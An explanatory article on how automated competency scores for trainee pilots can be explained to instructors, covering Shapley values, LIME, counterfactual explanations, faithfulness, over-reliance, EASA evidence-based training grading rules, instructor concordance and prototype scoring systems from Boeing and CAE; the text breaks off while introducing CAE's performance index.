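# Explaining automated competency scores to training instructors

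## Scores, explanations and the instructor's decision

Automated competency assessment uses software to judge how well a trainee demonstrates a capability that a course aims to teach. The software analyzes recorded performance, which may be the control inputs and radio calls from a flight simulator session, the movements of a surgical instrument, or the log of a student's activity in an online course. The instructor receives either a grade or an estimate of the chance that the trainee will fail later. The models that produce these outputs often combine many inputs in ways that nobody can follow by inspection, so developers add explanations, which are short accounts in words, numbers or pictures of what led to an output. The field that studies these explanations is called explainable artificial intelligence.

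A trainee pilot might fly an engine failure in the simulator and receive 2 out of 5 from the software for workload management, the ability to put tasks in order and keep some attention in reserve. The instructor, who watched the same exercise, would have given a 3. She can accept the grade or override it. She also has to choose the next exercise, and she may add a training session or delay the trainee's release to the next stage, which costs money and uses a place in the schedule. The score alone is little help with these decisions because it does not show what the trainee did or how to correct it.

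Instructors normally reason from *observable behaviours*, which are described actions that an assessor can see or hear, such as handing a task to the other pilot when the pace picks up. Software more often starts from *metrics*, which are quantities it computes from the recording, such as the seconds between a warning and the first response. If an explanation gives only metrics, the instructor has to work out which behaviour and which competency they relate to. A competency-level explanation makes that connection for her.

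### Grades and forecasts

A competency grade is a judgement of past performance, so the evidence for it already exists. A useful explanation shows the instructor which behaviours counted, when they occurred in the exercise, and what standard they were judged against. She can then replay two minutes of the session and see whether she agrees.

Suppose that the same pilot also receives an estimate of 31 per cent for failing the check at the end of the stage. This is a forecast, so there is no recording of the check to replay, and a single result cannot show whether the estimate was right, because a pass would not prove it wrong. A training organization can verify such estimates only over many trainees, by counting whether about 31 in every 100 with that estimate go on to fail. The explanation therefore has a different purpose, which is to show what raised the estimate and which trainees the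 pilot was compared with. If the instructor is to act on it, the explanation must also show whether changing those factors would lower the real chance of failure. This is difficult because an input can predict failure without causing it. For example, a long gap between sessions may be associated with failure because skills fade, or because struggling trainees put off their next booking.

Confusing a grade with a forecast harms trainees. An instructor who lets a forecast influence a grade marks the trainee down for something that has not happened. Treating a single low grade as a forecast may hold back a trainee who had a bad afternoon.

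### Explaining the model and explaining one trainee's score

A *global* explanation describes what a model relies on across all trainees, while a *local* explanation describes why it gave one trainee a particular score. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, link global explanations to scientific understanding and detecting bias, and local ones to justifying a specific decision.

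The two can disagree, as an invented model shows. It estimates a trainee's chance of failing the check from the number of radio calls missed over the last five sessions and the number of days since the last session. The estimate starts at 3 per cent and rises by 2 percentage points for every missed call and 1 point for every day. The average trainee has missed 6 calls and had their last session 5 days ago, so the average estimate is 3 + 12 + 5 = 20 per cent. Missed calls typically vary by 3 either side of the average, which moves the estimate by 6 points. Gaps typically vary by only 2 days, which moves it by 2 points. Across the cohort, missed calls therefore matter more.

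Our trainee pilot has missed 6 calls and last flew 16 days ago. The estimate is 3 + 12 + 16 = 31 per cent, which is 11 points above the average, and all 11 points come from the gap since the last flight. Missed calls, the top input on the global list, add nothing to the difference because this trainee has missed exactly the average number. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin observed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that an input that matters overall may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. An instructor with only the global list would probably schedule radio drills.

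However, a contribution of zero from missed calls means only "no different from the average here", not that there is no room for improvement. The model still uses missed calls, and a trainee with the same gap and no missed calls would have an estimate of 19 per cent.

### Shapley values

The sums above are a *feature attribution*, which divides a model's output into contributions from its inputs. The example followed a rule that Lundberg and Lee (2017) give in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* for models that add up weighted inputs. If the inputs vary independently of one another, each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the trainee's value and the average value.

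In most models, the effect of one input depends on the values of others, so the size of its contribution depends on when it is counted. Saqr and López-Pernas demonstrate this in *Individualized Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a tutorial for education researchers, with a model that predicts final grades from eleven measures of activity in an online course. The average prediction was 68.49, and the prediction for one student was 64.87. They first used a method called Break Down, which adds the inputs one at a time and records how the prediction changes. In one order, the student's course views raised the predicted grade by 0.44 points, but in another they lowered it by 0.36, so a tutor could have drawn opposite advice from the same model about the same student.

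Shapley values remove this dependence by averaging over every possible order. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In this use the inputs are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The contribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

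Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the values in $S$ are known. The square bracket is the change in expected output when the value of $i$ also becomes known. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value of an input is therefore the average change in expected output from revealing it, across all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. Eleven inputs have almost 40 million orders, so software usually works from a sample of them.

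The contributions add up to the score minus a baseline:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for this trainee and $\phi_0$ is the baseline, usually the average output. For the student in the tutorial, infrequent forum posts took away 2.06 points and irregular posting took away 1.37. The number of sessions added 0.78, and the other eight inputs together took away 0.97. The total is −3.62, which is the distance from 68.49 to 64.87. Lundberg and Lee, whose method SHAP applies Shapley values to model predictions, proved that no other additive attribution has this property together with two further ones: a missing input receives nothing, and an input never loses credit when the model changes so as to depend on it more.

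These guarantees cover only how the score is divided, so they hold equally for a wrong prediction. When Saqr and López-Pernas tried their model on 57 students, the largest error was almost 22 points, six times the gap that the student's contributions account for.

The baseline also deserves more attention than it usually gets. Shapley values explain why a trainee received her score rather than the baseline score, which depends on the comparison group. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the usual baseline, the average output, may not correspond to any actual case, so nobody would have expected that score. If the same pilot is compared with the ten best trainees in the cohort, who missed 2 calls on average and also had a gap of 5 days, the baseline falls to 12 per cent. Her estimate is still 31 per cent, but missed calls, which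 contributed nothing before, now contribute 8 points, while the gap still contributes 11.

Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes that the comparison group should depend on the question. An instructor who wants to know why a trainee is not yet ready for release needs a comparison with trainees who were ready. A chart that does not name its comparison group can be misread.

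Explanations can mislead more seriously because of how they handle unknown values. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) constructed a hiring model for a removals company that recommends all men and no women. In their invented data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the original formulation of SHAP gives 0.05 of the credit to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, although the model ignores lifting. This is because it fills in unknown values with those that usually accompany the known ones, and a good lifter in these data is always a man. A variant that fills them in without regard to the known values gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. Metrics of trainee performance tend to rise and fall together, so an instructor could easily receive an attribution that includes a behaviour the model never used.

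### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, approximates the complex model with a simple one that only has to be accurate for cases similar to the one being explained. The software makes many altered copies of the trainee's record by switching parts of it off, and runs every copy through the original model. It then fits a short weighted sum to the results, prioritising the copies closest to the real record. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The sum has to match the original model closely near this trainee's record and be short enough for a person to read. If the original model is highly non-linear even among similar records, no short sum will match it closely, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. The software can report how good the match is. For the student with the predicted grade of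 64.87 it was 0.41, where 1 would be perfect, so the chart described the model rather loosely. Other methods may give different explanations, since Swamy found in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) that explanation methods can disagree systematically about the same students and models.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the score to change. For the pilot, it might be "with a gap of 5 days instead of 16, the estimate would have been 20 per cent". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the format for people affected by automated decisions. Their standard example is an applicant who would have obtained a loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. The software looks for a record that yields the desired output and is as close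 as possible to the real one. A suitable measure of distance keeps the number of changed inputs small. The reader doesn't need to know how the model works internally.

Not every such statement is useful to an instructor. In one demonstration, Wachter and colleagues trained a model to predict first-year law school grades from earlier grades, an entrance examination and race. For one Black student with an examination score of 28, the counterfactual was that the model would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. This is valuable to an auditor because it shows that the model depends on race, but a tutor cannot act on it. An explanation is *actionable* when it names a change that the instructor can make and that would help the trainee.

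Wachter and colleagues assume no knowledge of cause and effect, so their counterfactuals describe how the model's output would change but leave open what would happen to the person. An earlier booking would lower the pilot's estimate, but it would make her a better pilot only if the gap had weakened her skills. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model could help experts who must choose an intervention, as an instructor does when planning next week's exercises.

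### Four separate questions

Discussions of explanations often conflate four questions: whether the score is right, whether the explanation is faithful, whether the instructor understands it, and whether it improves her decision. Answering one of them well does not answer the others.

Whether a score is right depends on what it measures. A forecast has to match later outcomes, while a grade has to match the judgement of qualified assessors, who do not always agree. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that judged whether tutors had praised students effectively. To establish the correct answers, two experienced tutors labelled the responses, reaching a kappa of 0.76 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and a learning scientist then decided the disputed cases.

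*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, yet the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Better user performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness, and neither is expert approval. If our pilot's score of 2 is explained as "slow to delegate" and the instructor agrees because that fits what she saw, her agreement shows that the explanation is plausible. Something else, such as a long silence on the radio, may have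 driven the score.

Tests of faithfulness are run on the model instead. A common one deletes the inputs the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfectly faithful explanations will probably never exist, and recommend asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of case. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests are all proxies with different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models.

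Understanding is easier to measure, since researchers can ask people to predict what the model will do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did this with 3,800 members of the public who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the model was presented with either two inputs or eight, and with its weights either visible or hidden. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely than others did when doing so would have helped. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the model's large errors on unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

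Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from what was unusual about some apartments. A further experiment supported this, because the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual apartments. People who saw the weights also corrected errors better in an experiment that asked for their own estimate before showing the model's. Pricing apartments is very different from grading pilots, but both measures would be easy to adopt. Instructors could grade a session before seeing the automated grade, and the software could flag unusual sessions.

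Whether the instructor's decision improves depends on when the instructor follows a score and when they do not. Over-reliance means accepting an automated score when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that both differ from trust, which is an attitude. An instructor may distrust a system and still sign off its grades because there is no time to challenge them. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor guide to what happens to trainees.

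Several recent experiments suggest that explanations make people agree with the software more often without making them better at spotting its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that reliance rose largely on trials where the prediction was wrong, while accuracy barely changed. Chen and colleagues tested 95 participants, including 47 trained tutors, and found that written reasons increased over-reliance but highlighted passages did not. Neither significantly affected accuracy, and both took more time. If explanations mainly produce agreement, their benefit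 depends on how often the score is right, and they protect trainees least when a persuasive reason accompanies a wrong grade, which is the case that matters most to trainees.

### Three kinds of test

The habit of keeping these questions apart comes largely from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who complained in 2017 that researchers judged explanations mostly by a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". They classified tests by who takes part and what the task is. The examples in the right-hand column apply this classification to the pilot's low grade.

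| Kind of test | People and task | Example for a workload-management grade |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, real task | Instructors grade sessions and plan further training with and without the explanation; researchers compare the plans and the trainees' later results |
| Human-grounded | Any people, simplified task | Volunteers read the explanation and predict the grade, or name the change that would have raised it |
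| Functionally-grounded | No people, formal proxy | A program deletes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the grade moves |

Tests further down the table take fewer resources but are less relevant to the instructor. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests without people most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of explanation, though they also allow them for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. For tests on the real task, they add the demanding baseline of how much an explanation written by a human would have helped. To apply this baseline, a training organization would compare the software's explanation with a colleague's two-line debriefing note.

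Few tests have involved real users. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies up to 2025 that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Design changes, including explanations, improved it in seven cases, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies involved novices, and only two involved people with experience of the domain or of AI.

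## How airline instructors must justify a grade

Airline instructors already have to give reasons for competency grades, so the rules they follow offer a standard for judging automated explanations. The most detailed rules are for evidence-based training, a programme of recurrent simulator training for qualified pilots. The programme develops and assesses general competencies, whereas older checks focus on how well a pilot flies particular manoeuvres. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that airlines adopt the programme voluntarily.

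The programme has at least six modules over three years. Each begins with an evaluation phase, a realistic flight in which the instructor assesses every competency. In the training phase that follows, the pilot practises set manoeuvres and flies further scenarios. Pilots carry passengers between modules, but may not do so if their grade is too low.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes its version of the binding rule as *ORO.FC.231 Evidence-based training*. Under it, an operator "shall" use a scale for each competency, mark on it the lowest acceptable level for line flying, and have procedures for dealing with low performance. The five grades come from EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ORO* (2021), which describes an accepted way of meeting the rule and mostly uses "should". An operator may propose a different scale if it can show that the scale is equivalent.

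### Nine competencies and five grades

EASA's guidance lists nine competencies, with 73 observable behaviours between them.

| Competency | Behaviours listed | One of them, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Application of knowledge | 7 | Knows where to find required information |
| Application of procedures and compliance with regulations | 7 | Operates aircraft systems correctly |
| Communication | 10 | Asks relevant and effective questions |
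| Flight path management, automation | 6 | Monitors the automation and its mode changes |
| Flight path management, manual control | 7 | Flies accurately and smoothly by hand |
| Leadership and teamwork | 11 | Engages others in planning |
| Problem-solving and decision-making | 9 | Considers appropriate options |
| Situation awareness and management of information | 7 | Checks information for gross errors |
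| Workload management | 9 | Delegates tasks |

Some of these are easy to see or hear. Others, such as showing "a positive interest in acquiring knowledge", need a lot of interpretation, which also matters for software that tries to detect them.

To grade a competency, the instructor considers how many of its behaviours the pilot showed, how often, and how safely the crew dealt with threats and errors. The guidance calls this the VENN model, and calls the sentence that describes each grade a word picture.

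| Grade | How many behaviours | How often | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few or hardly any | Rarely | Unsafe situation |
| 2 | Some | Occasionally | Not an unsafe situation |
| 3 | Many | Regularly | Safe situation |
| 4 | Most | Regularly | Safe situation |
| 5 | All or almost all | Always | Enhanced safety, effectiveness and efficiency |

Instructors count only the behaviours that the situation required, so a pilot who never needed help is not marked down for not asking for it. A situation is unsafe when the safety margin has shrunk unacceptably.

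The three columns can indicate different grades. *Competency Assessment and Evaluation for Pilots, Instructors and Evaluators* (2023), from the airlines' trade association IATA, uses the lowest of the three. It treats the number of behaviours as evidence that the pilot has acquired the competency, their frequency as evidence that it is robust, and the outcome as evidence that it works against threats and errors. In one of its examples, a pilot shows many of the behaviours but only occasionally, with a safe outcome. In another, a pilot shows many of them regularly but reacts too late on a few occasions, which briefly reduces the safety margin. Both performances are graded 2, minimally acceptable, so an explanation that gives only the grade doesn't show that the first pilot needs to become more consistent and the second needs to act sooner.

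EASA's advisory *EBT Manual* (2024) calls for a comprehensive judgement and rejects treating the columns as a formula. A program could apply IATA's rule exactly and show its working, if it counted the behaviours correctly. But a comprehensive judgement has no formula to show, so a model can only imitate the resulting grades.

### From observation to a grade of 2

Instructors should first observe the session and take short notes, then classify the notes under behaviours and competencies, then look for the root cause, and only then choose a grade. According to the EASA manual, instructors normally classify their notes after the simulator session and before the debriefing, and they should use the pilot's own account to help find the root cause.

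Suppose an engine fails during the climb while a captain is flying. She stays calm and gets the aircraft under control before doing anything else. The first officer offers to brief the cabin crew, but she does it herself while still flying. A controller's call interrupts the checklist, and nobody returns to it until the first officer notices three minutes later. Before landing, she asks him to calculate the landing distance and checks his figure. At two other busy points in the evaluation, she again keeps every task for herself.

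The instructor's notes match several of the nine workload behaviours. The captain exercised self-control, put tasks in a sensible order and cross-checked a result. She delegated at one of four opportunities, turned down help, and needed prompting to recover from an interruption. Overall, she showed some of the behaviours occasionally.

The crew finished the checklist before anything depended on it, so the situation never became unsafe, which rules out a 1. The pilot did not show many of the behaviours regularly, as a 3 requires, so the instructor gives a 2. The grade covers the whole phase, so she could have handled the engine failure the same way and still received a 3 if she had shared the work well for the rest of the flight.

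The unfinished checklist might also count against application of procedures. Workload is the more likely root cause if the captain explains in the debriefing that she lost her place while answering the controller, but not if she believed the remaining items were optional. A simulator recording would look the same in both cases. The EASA manual warns that instructors may blame knowledge or procedures for every pilot's shortcomings. It also shows that one event can justify different grades in different competencies. For example, a crew that selects the wrong altitude and later catches the mistake might receive a 2, 3 or 4 for procedures and a 5 for situation awareness.

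### What goes into the record

The guidance defines four levels of detail. Level 0 records only whether the pilot is competent, and level 1 gives a number for each competency. Level 2 adds the observable behaviours. Level 3 holds other data the operator has chosen in advance, such as whether the pilot calculated the landing distance. Every evaluation needs at least level 1, and a grade of 1 or 2 also needs level 2.

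According to the EASA manual, trainees need these records to show which behaviours were present or missing, airlines need both behaviours and numbers, and the aviation authority mainly needs to know who is competent. The manual describes the number as secondary for the trainee. An automated score without behaviours therefore leaves out the part that the trainee can use.

The written reason can still be very short. *Standardised metrics and methods for instructor concordance assurance* (Ramsdale, Lintott and colleagues, 2024), a report commissioned by EASA, suggests recording one or two behaviours for a grade of 1 or 2. These should be the root cause, or behaviours whose absence could have significantly affected the outcome. For the captain, "did not delegate" and "did not recover from an interruption" would be enough.

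Behaviours link what the instructor saw to a competency. The CAA's *GM2 ORO.FC.231(d)(1) Evidence-based training* states that they "are not to be used as a checklist", and EASA's guidance has the same wording. An instructor who simply counted how many of nine workload behaviours a pilot showed would penalize the pilot for omitting some that the flight never required, and could miss the one omission that endangered the flight. Software that lists every behaviour it detects would encourage the same mistake.

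According to the EASA manual, some instructors decide on a grade first and then look for behaviours to justify it. The resulting reason may be plausible, but it is not faithful, because it did not produce the grade. Ramsdale and colleagues, however, tell instructors to trust their professional perceptions and not to talk themselves out of a grade by hunting for behaviours. They suggest that instructors who cannot identify the root cause of a problem ask what they would have to do to fix it. This question leads directly to the next exercise, and developers could apply it to automated explanations too.

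A missing grade also needs an explanation. "Not observed" is used in exceptional cases when the instructor could not assess one or two competencies in an evaluation or training scenario. The airline can use this information to improve the programme or the instructors' standardization. "Left in blank" applies to manoeuvres practice, which gives no opportunity to observe some competencies. Neither is a low grade, and software that replaced either with a zero or an average would record a grade for performance the instructor had not assessed.

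### What a low grade sets in motion

EASA's guidance attaches these consequences to grades of 1 and 2. The CAA's *AMC4 ORO.FC.231(d)(1) Evidence-based training* contains the same conditions.

| Grades | What should follow |
|---|---|
| One 2 | The pilot is competent; the instructor records the behaviours |
| A 2 in one module, then a 2 in the same competency in the next module's evaluation | Tailored training in that module's scenario phase |
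| A 2 in the same competency in three consecutive modules | Tailored training; if the grade is still 2 afterwards, additional simulator training within three months |
| A 2 in more than three competencies in one evaluation | Tailored training; if more than three are still at 2 when the module ends, additional simulator training within three months |
| A 2 in five or more competencies in one simulator session | No release to unsupervised line flying |
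| A 1 in any competency | Additional simulator training and a record of the behaviours; no release to unsupervised line flying until every competency reaches the minimum |

Tailored training normally changes the content of a session the pilot would fly anyway, while additional training means an extra session.

The wording on release is that the pilot "should not be released to unsupervised line operations". The binding rule is firmer, since a module is complete only when the pilot has demonstrated acceptable performance in all observed competencies. Any contingency procedures for interrupted or missed modules "shall ensure" that a pilot below the minimum does not continue line operations.

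Whether the rule in the second row of the table applies depends on which competency the instructor chooses. If one instructor attributes an unfinished checklist to workload and the next attributes a similar lapse to procedures, the pilot has two grades of 2 in different competencies and the rule does not apply. An automated scoring system could cause the same problem by assigning the right grade to the wrong competency.

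An example policy from IATA also requires tailored training after a single grade of 2 if the instructor judges that the pilot will not reach a 3 next time. The instructor then needs to give reasons for this forecast as well as for the grade.

### How far instructors agree

The binding rule requires every operator to show that its instructors have "sufficient concordance", but it does not specify a figure. Concordance includes agreement, meaning that instructors give the same grade as one another, and alignment, meaning that they give the grade the operator considers correct. Instructors can agree closely without being aligned, for example if they are all too lenient.

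Halldale's *EATS Data* (2025) describes an analysis of 2,662 instructor ratings that Frank Steiner, head of the company conavitra, presented at the European training conference EATS. The instructors had graded standardized videos for which the operator had already set the correct grades. When at least one competency deserved a 1 or 2, only 67.7 per cent of instructors found a training need, even though a low grade in any competency counted, including the wrong one. When every competency deserved at least a 3, 28.2 per cent of instructors still found a training need.

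The second figure may be less serious than it looks, because an instructor who grades nine competencies has nine chances to enter a mistaken low grade. If the mistakes were independent, a 3.6 per cent chance of one in each competency would give a 28.2 per cent chance of at least one overall. Halldale's account does not give the number of instructors or videos. Steiner used the results to recommend concordance training.

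Live grades look very different from video grades. Ramsdale and colleagues show one operator's grades for captains, in which 1s and 2s together make up between 0 and 0.9 per cent of the grades for each competency. Added up across all competencies, they could affect at most about 4 per cent of evaluations. The live and video grades come from different pilots and possibly different airlines, so the comparison is rough. Still, the difference may arise because instructors expect faults in a training video or hesitate to mark down a colleague. Error rates measured on videos should not be applied directly to the simulator.

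The same instructor can grade the same flight differently. Moncion, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Utilising Video Recordings to Assess Student Pilot Performance*, asked five flight instructors to grade student pilots on a four-point scale, first during a simulated flight and again from a recording. Sixty per cent of grades stayed the same, 20.4 per cent changed slightly and 19.6 per cent had major changes, "of which 4.2% changed to or from the failing mark". Agreement was moderate to substantial by weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. The recordings may have missed something the instructors relied on, or the instructors may have been inconsistent, and the study's design cannot show which. The students were also at the start of their training, where practice differs from airlines. Moncion, Cao and Kearns (2024), in *Creating Competency-based Assessment Grade Sheets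 and a Rubric for Private Pilot Licence*, note that instructors in Canada do not normally grade student pilots during flight training.

More data does not necessarily make instructors more accurate. In the dissertation *An Application of Cognitive Load Theory*, flight instructors could not rate students' landings accurately from the aircraft's digital data, whether they received it alone or with traditional information. Receiving only the digital data also added to their mental load.

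Ramsdale and colleagues describe two ways of measuring concordance. The first uses grades from real evaluations. For each competency, the analyst calculates the share of pilots to whom each instructor gave a particular grade, and looks for instructors far outside the range of their colleagues. In one example, an instructor gave a 4 for procedures to about 34 per cent of pilots, while the median instructor gave it to about 73 per cent. The analyst then checks what grades other instructors gave the same pilots. This step is necessary because unusual grades do not always mean that the instructor is biased. According to the EASA manual, some instructors mainly teach pilots who need remedial training.

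In the second method, groups of 10 to 15 instructors anonymously grade a recording of about 40 minutes, and the organizers compare the results with grades set by a panel of experienced instructors. In the example results, the panel gave a 2 for procedures, and 46.4 per cent of instructors agreed. Another 10.5 per cent gave a 1, and the remaining 43 per cent or so saw no need for training in that competency. For communication, the panel gave a 1. Only 50.4 per cent of instructors did the same, although 97.3 per cent gave a 1 or a 2. Ramsdale and colleagues conclude that the instructors clearly identified the risk. That conclusion is generous, because a 1 keeps a pilot off the line and a single 2 does not. They suggest a target of 95 per cent agreement on whether a pilot is competent.

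### Training a model on these grades

A model that learns from instructors' grades can appear to be wrong even when its grade is correct. On the recording above, a program that gave the panel's grade of 2 for procedures would disagree with more than half of the instructors. If a developer tested the program against one instructor's grades, the result would depend mostly on which instructor had been on duty.

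Having more graders helps when some instructors are strict and others lenient, because their errors tend to cancel out over many grades. But if nearly all of them are lenient, the model learns the leniency, and an accurate explanation of its output will describe a lenient standard. For a similar reason, EASA tells airlines in its guidance to compare their grades with the older pass criteria every three years. In EASA's example, an airline grades 3 per cent of pilots as 1 when only 0.5 per cent would have failed the older check, which may mean that its instructors are too strict. The same comparison would be a sensible test of a model.

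Low grades are also rare. In Ramsdale and colleagues' example, 99.4 per cent of the captains' grades for workload management were 3 or 4. A program that never gave a grade below 3 would almost always be right about who was below average, but it would never find a pilot who needed help. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure, and developers should report separately how many low grades a model finds and how many it gives by mistake.

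The reasons behind the grades are even harder to obtain. Ramsdale and colleagues recommend that instructors delete their notes after grading, to protect the people involved, and that they select no behaviours when they give a 3. Halldale's *Why Competency-Based Training Can't Scale Without Intelligence* describes electronic forms with a button that sets every competency to 3. A developer may therefore have thousands of grades but only a few short reasons, some of which instructors chose after deciding the grade. A model trained to write explanations from these records would learn what instructors write down, which may differ from what they noticed.

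A better data set would contain independent grades from several instructors for each recording, along with the behaviours each instructor noted before choosing a grade. It would also keep their disagreements. The software could then show an instructor that, of 15 colleagues who graded similar performances, seven gave a 2 and six gave a 3, so she would know when a one-grade difference is worth arguing about.

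## Automated scoring of pilots' competencies

Developers who lack reliable grades to train a model on can write the scoring rules by hand. Boeing did this in its Behavior Detection System, a prototype that Boyer, Olson and Yehlik describe in *Automated Event-Based Competency Analysis* (2024). The Canadian flight simulator and pilot training company CAE combined hand-written rules with models trained on instructors' grades. An instructor who questions a score would get very different evidence from the two systems.

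### Scoring one event at a time

In Boeing's system, an author defines an event, such as a fuel leak. The definition states how the software recognizes the event, which circumstances matter, and what the pilot should do and when. The author then links the expected response to one or more observable behaviours. When the event occurs in a session, the software compares the pilot's actions with the expected response and stores the result with those behaviours.

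Whether an action is right can depend on the circumstances. Boyer and colleagues give the example of a military pilot who notices a malfunction. Whether the pilot should tell the flight lead immediately depends on how serious the malfunction is and whether the mission has reached a critical point. Software can check the response once an author has written both conditions into the event.

Scenario authors can reuse events in other scenarios, and they don't have to predict every route a pilot might take through a flight. The method also fits the European guidance that instructors should count only the behaviours a situation required, because the author links each event to the behaviours it requires.

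Boeing tested the system with a fuel leak on a desktop trainer. The pilot had to:

1. notice the changing fuel flow and the growing imbalance in fuel levels;
2. close the crossfeed valve, which connects the left and right sides of the fuel system;
3. shut down the engine on the affected side;
4. calculate the aircraft's performance, allowing for the leak and the weather;
5. divert to the nearest suitable airport.

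The pilot did all this with mouse clicks, so the test did not cover manual flying or communication within a crew. The software looked for five behaviours from three competencies.

Such a system could explain a result in a single line, such as "The imbalance appeared at 12:40, the pilot closed the valve at 13:25, and the rule allowed 30 seconds" (the times are invented). The instructor can replay those 45 seconds and decide whether she agrees. The explanation is faithful because it quotes the rule that produced the result. The rule could still be a bad one, but instructors are well placed to judge that.

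### Eight instructors and two recordings

Boyer and colleagues recruited two former airline pilots to act as students and eight flight instructors to assess them. All ten worked for Boeing. The instructors received a list of the relevant behaviours and wrote down the actions they expected to see. They then watched a recording, noted what the pilot actually did, and compared their notes with the software's output. Finally, they rated their agreement with the output from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

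| Behaviour, shortened | Competency | First recording | Second recording | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies procedures in good time | Procedures | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.36 |
| Monitors the status of aircraft systems | Procedures | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.09 |
| Seeks accurate information | Problem-solving | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.00 |
| Monitors and assesses the aircraft's state | Situation awareness | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.81 |
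| Develops contingency plans | Situation awareness | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.09 |

On this scale, 4 means "somewhat agree" and 5 means "mostly agree". For contingency plans, the average for the first recording was only 3 ("somewhat disagree"), which the overall figure does not show.

The instructors' reasons for disagreeing with the software are more informative than the average agreement. Four of the ten listed objections concerned when a pilot opened the crossfeed valve. The rules did not cover the exact timing, so the software credited pilots who some instructors thought had acted too early. This omission lowered agreement on two behaviours in two different competencies, but an author could easily correct it by adding the missing rule. Another four concerned the choice of airport, where the trainer's weather data left no obvious best answer. A fixed rule is poorly suited to assessing such a choice,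 and the instructor needs to hear the pilot's reasoning.

The study cannot show how often the software is right, because only two pilots flew, although eight instructors rated the output. A system that misjudged one performance in three would still have a 44 per cent chance of judging both correctly. The number of ratings is also slightly unclear. The averages fit 11 ratings per behaviour, but eight instructors, three of whom watched only one recording, should have produced 13. Both pilots were experienced, so the study provides little evidence of how well the software detects real trainees' mistakes. Although the instructors made their own notes first, the published figures measure how acceptable they found the output after seeing it, which is an easier test than whether they and the software independently found the same behaviours.

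Boyer and colleagues also asked whether seeing the output changed the instructors' own assessments, but they report no result and suggest the comparison for future research. That result would have been the most useful one for deciding whether to give instructors the output.

### Linking events to a training record

One missed step is weak evidence about a competency, so an instructor would want to see whether it recurs. *Beyond Assessment* (Bell, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes CHECK-SIX, a system for the US Air Force that collects simulator data and instructors' grade sheets in a network of linked competencies. In the paper's theoretical example, a student is weak in "Mission Execution". The instructor opens that heading and follows the low results down through application of procedures and emergency procedures to a single learning objective, recognizing the signs of a non-critical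 emergency, which she can then teach.

Bell and colleagues call this root cause analysis, but the search locates the weakness without finding its cause. The student may miss the signs because he doesn't know them or because he is too busy to look. The network also passes evidence along its links, so one result can change the estimates for several competencies. When an instructor sees three weak competencies, all three may reflect the same mistake, and the display should make that clear.

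Bell and colleagues do not evaluate the system with instructors, although such records may soon affect students' progress. In Holloman Air Force Base's *Competency Mapping Streamlines Air Force Pilot Training, Boosts Readiness*, an officer says machine learning will identify when a student is ready to advance.

### CAE's performance index

CAE's simulators record more than 700 flight parameters, such as pitch angle and vertical speed, between 10 and 60 times a second. *Pilot performance assessment using a hybrid expert system and machine learning* (Delisle, Lodi and colleagues, 2023) uses these data to grade one exercise, an engine failure during take-off at a speed where the pilot must normally continue. Ninety-seven instructors had graded 4,454 examples of the exercise, flown by 1,921 pilots, from 1 (fail) to 4 (exceeds expectations). These grades cover the technical execution of the manoeuvre,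 and the paper leaves non-technical skills to future work.

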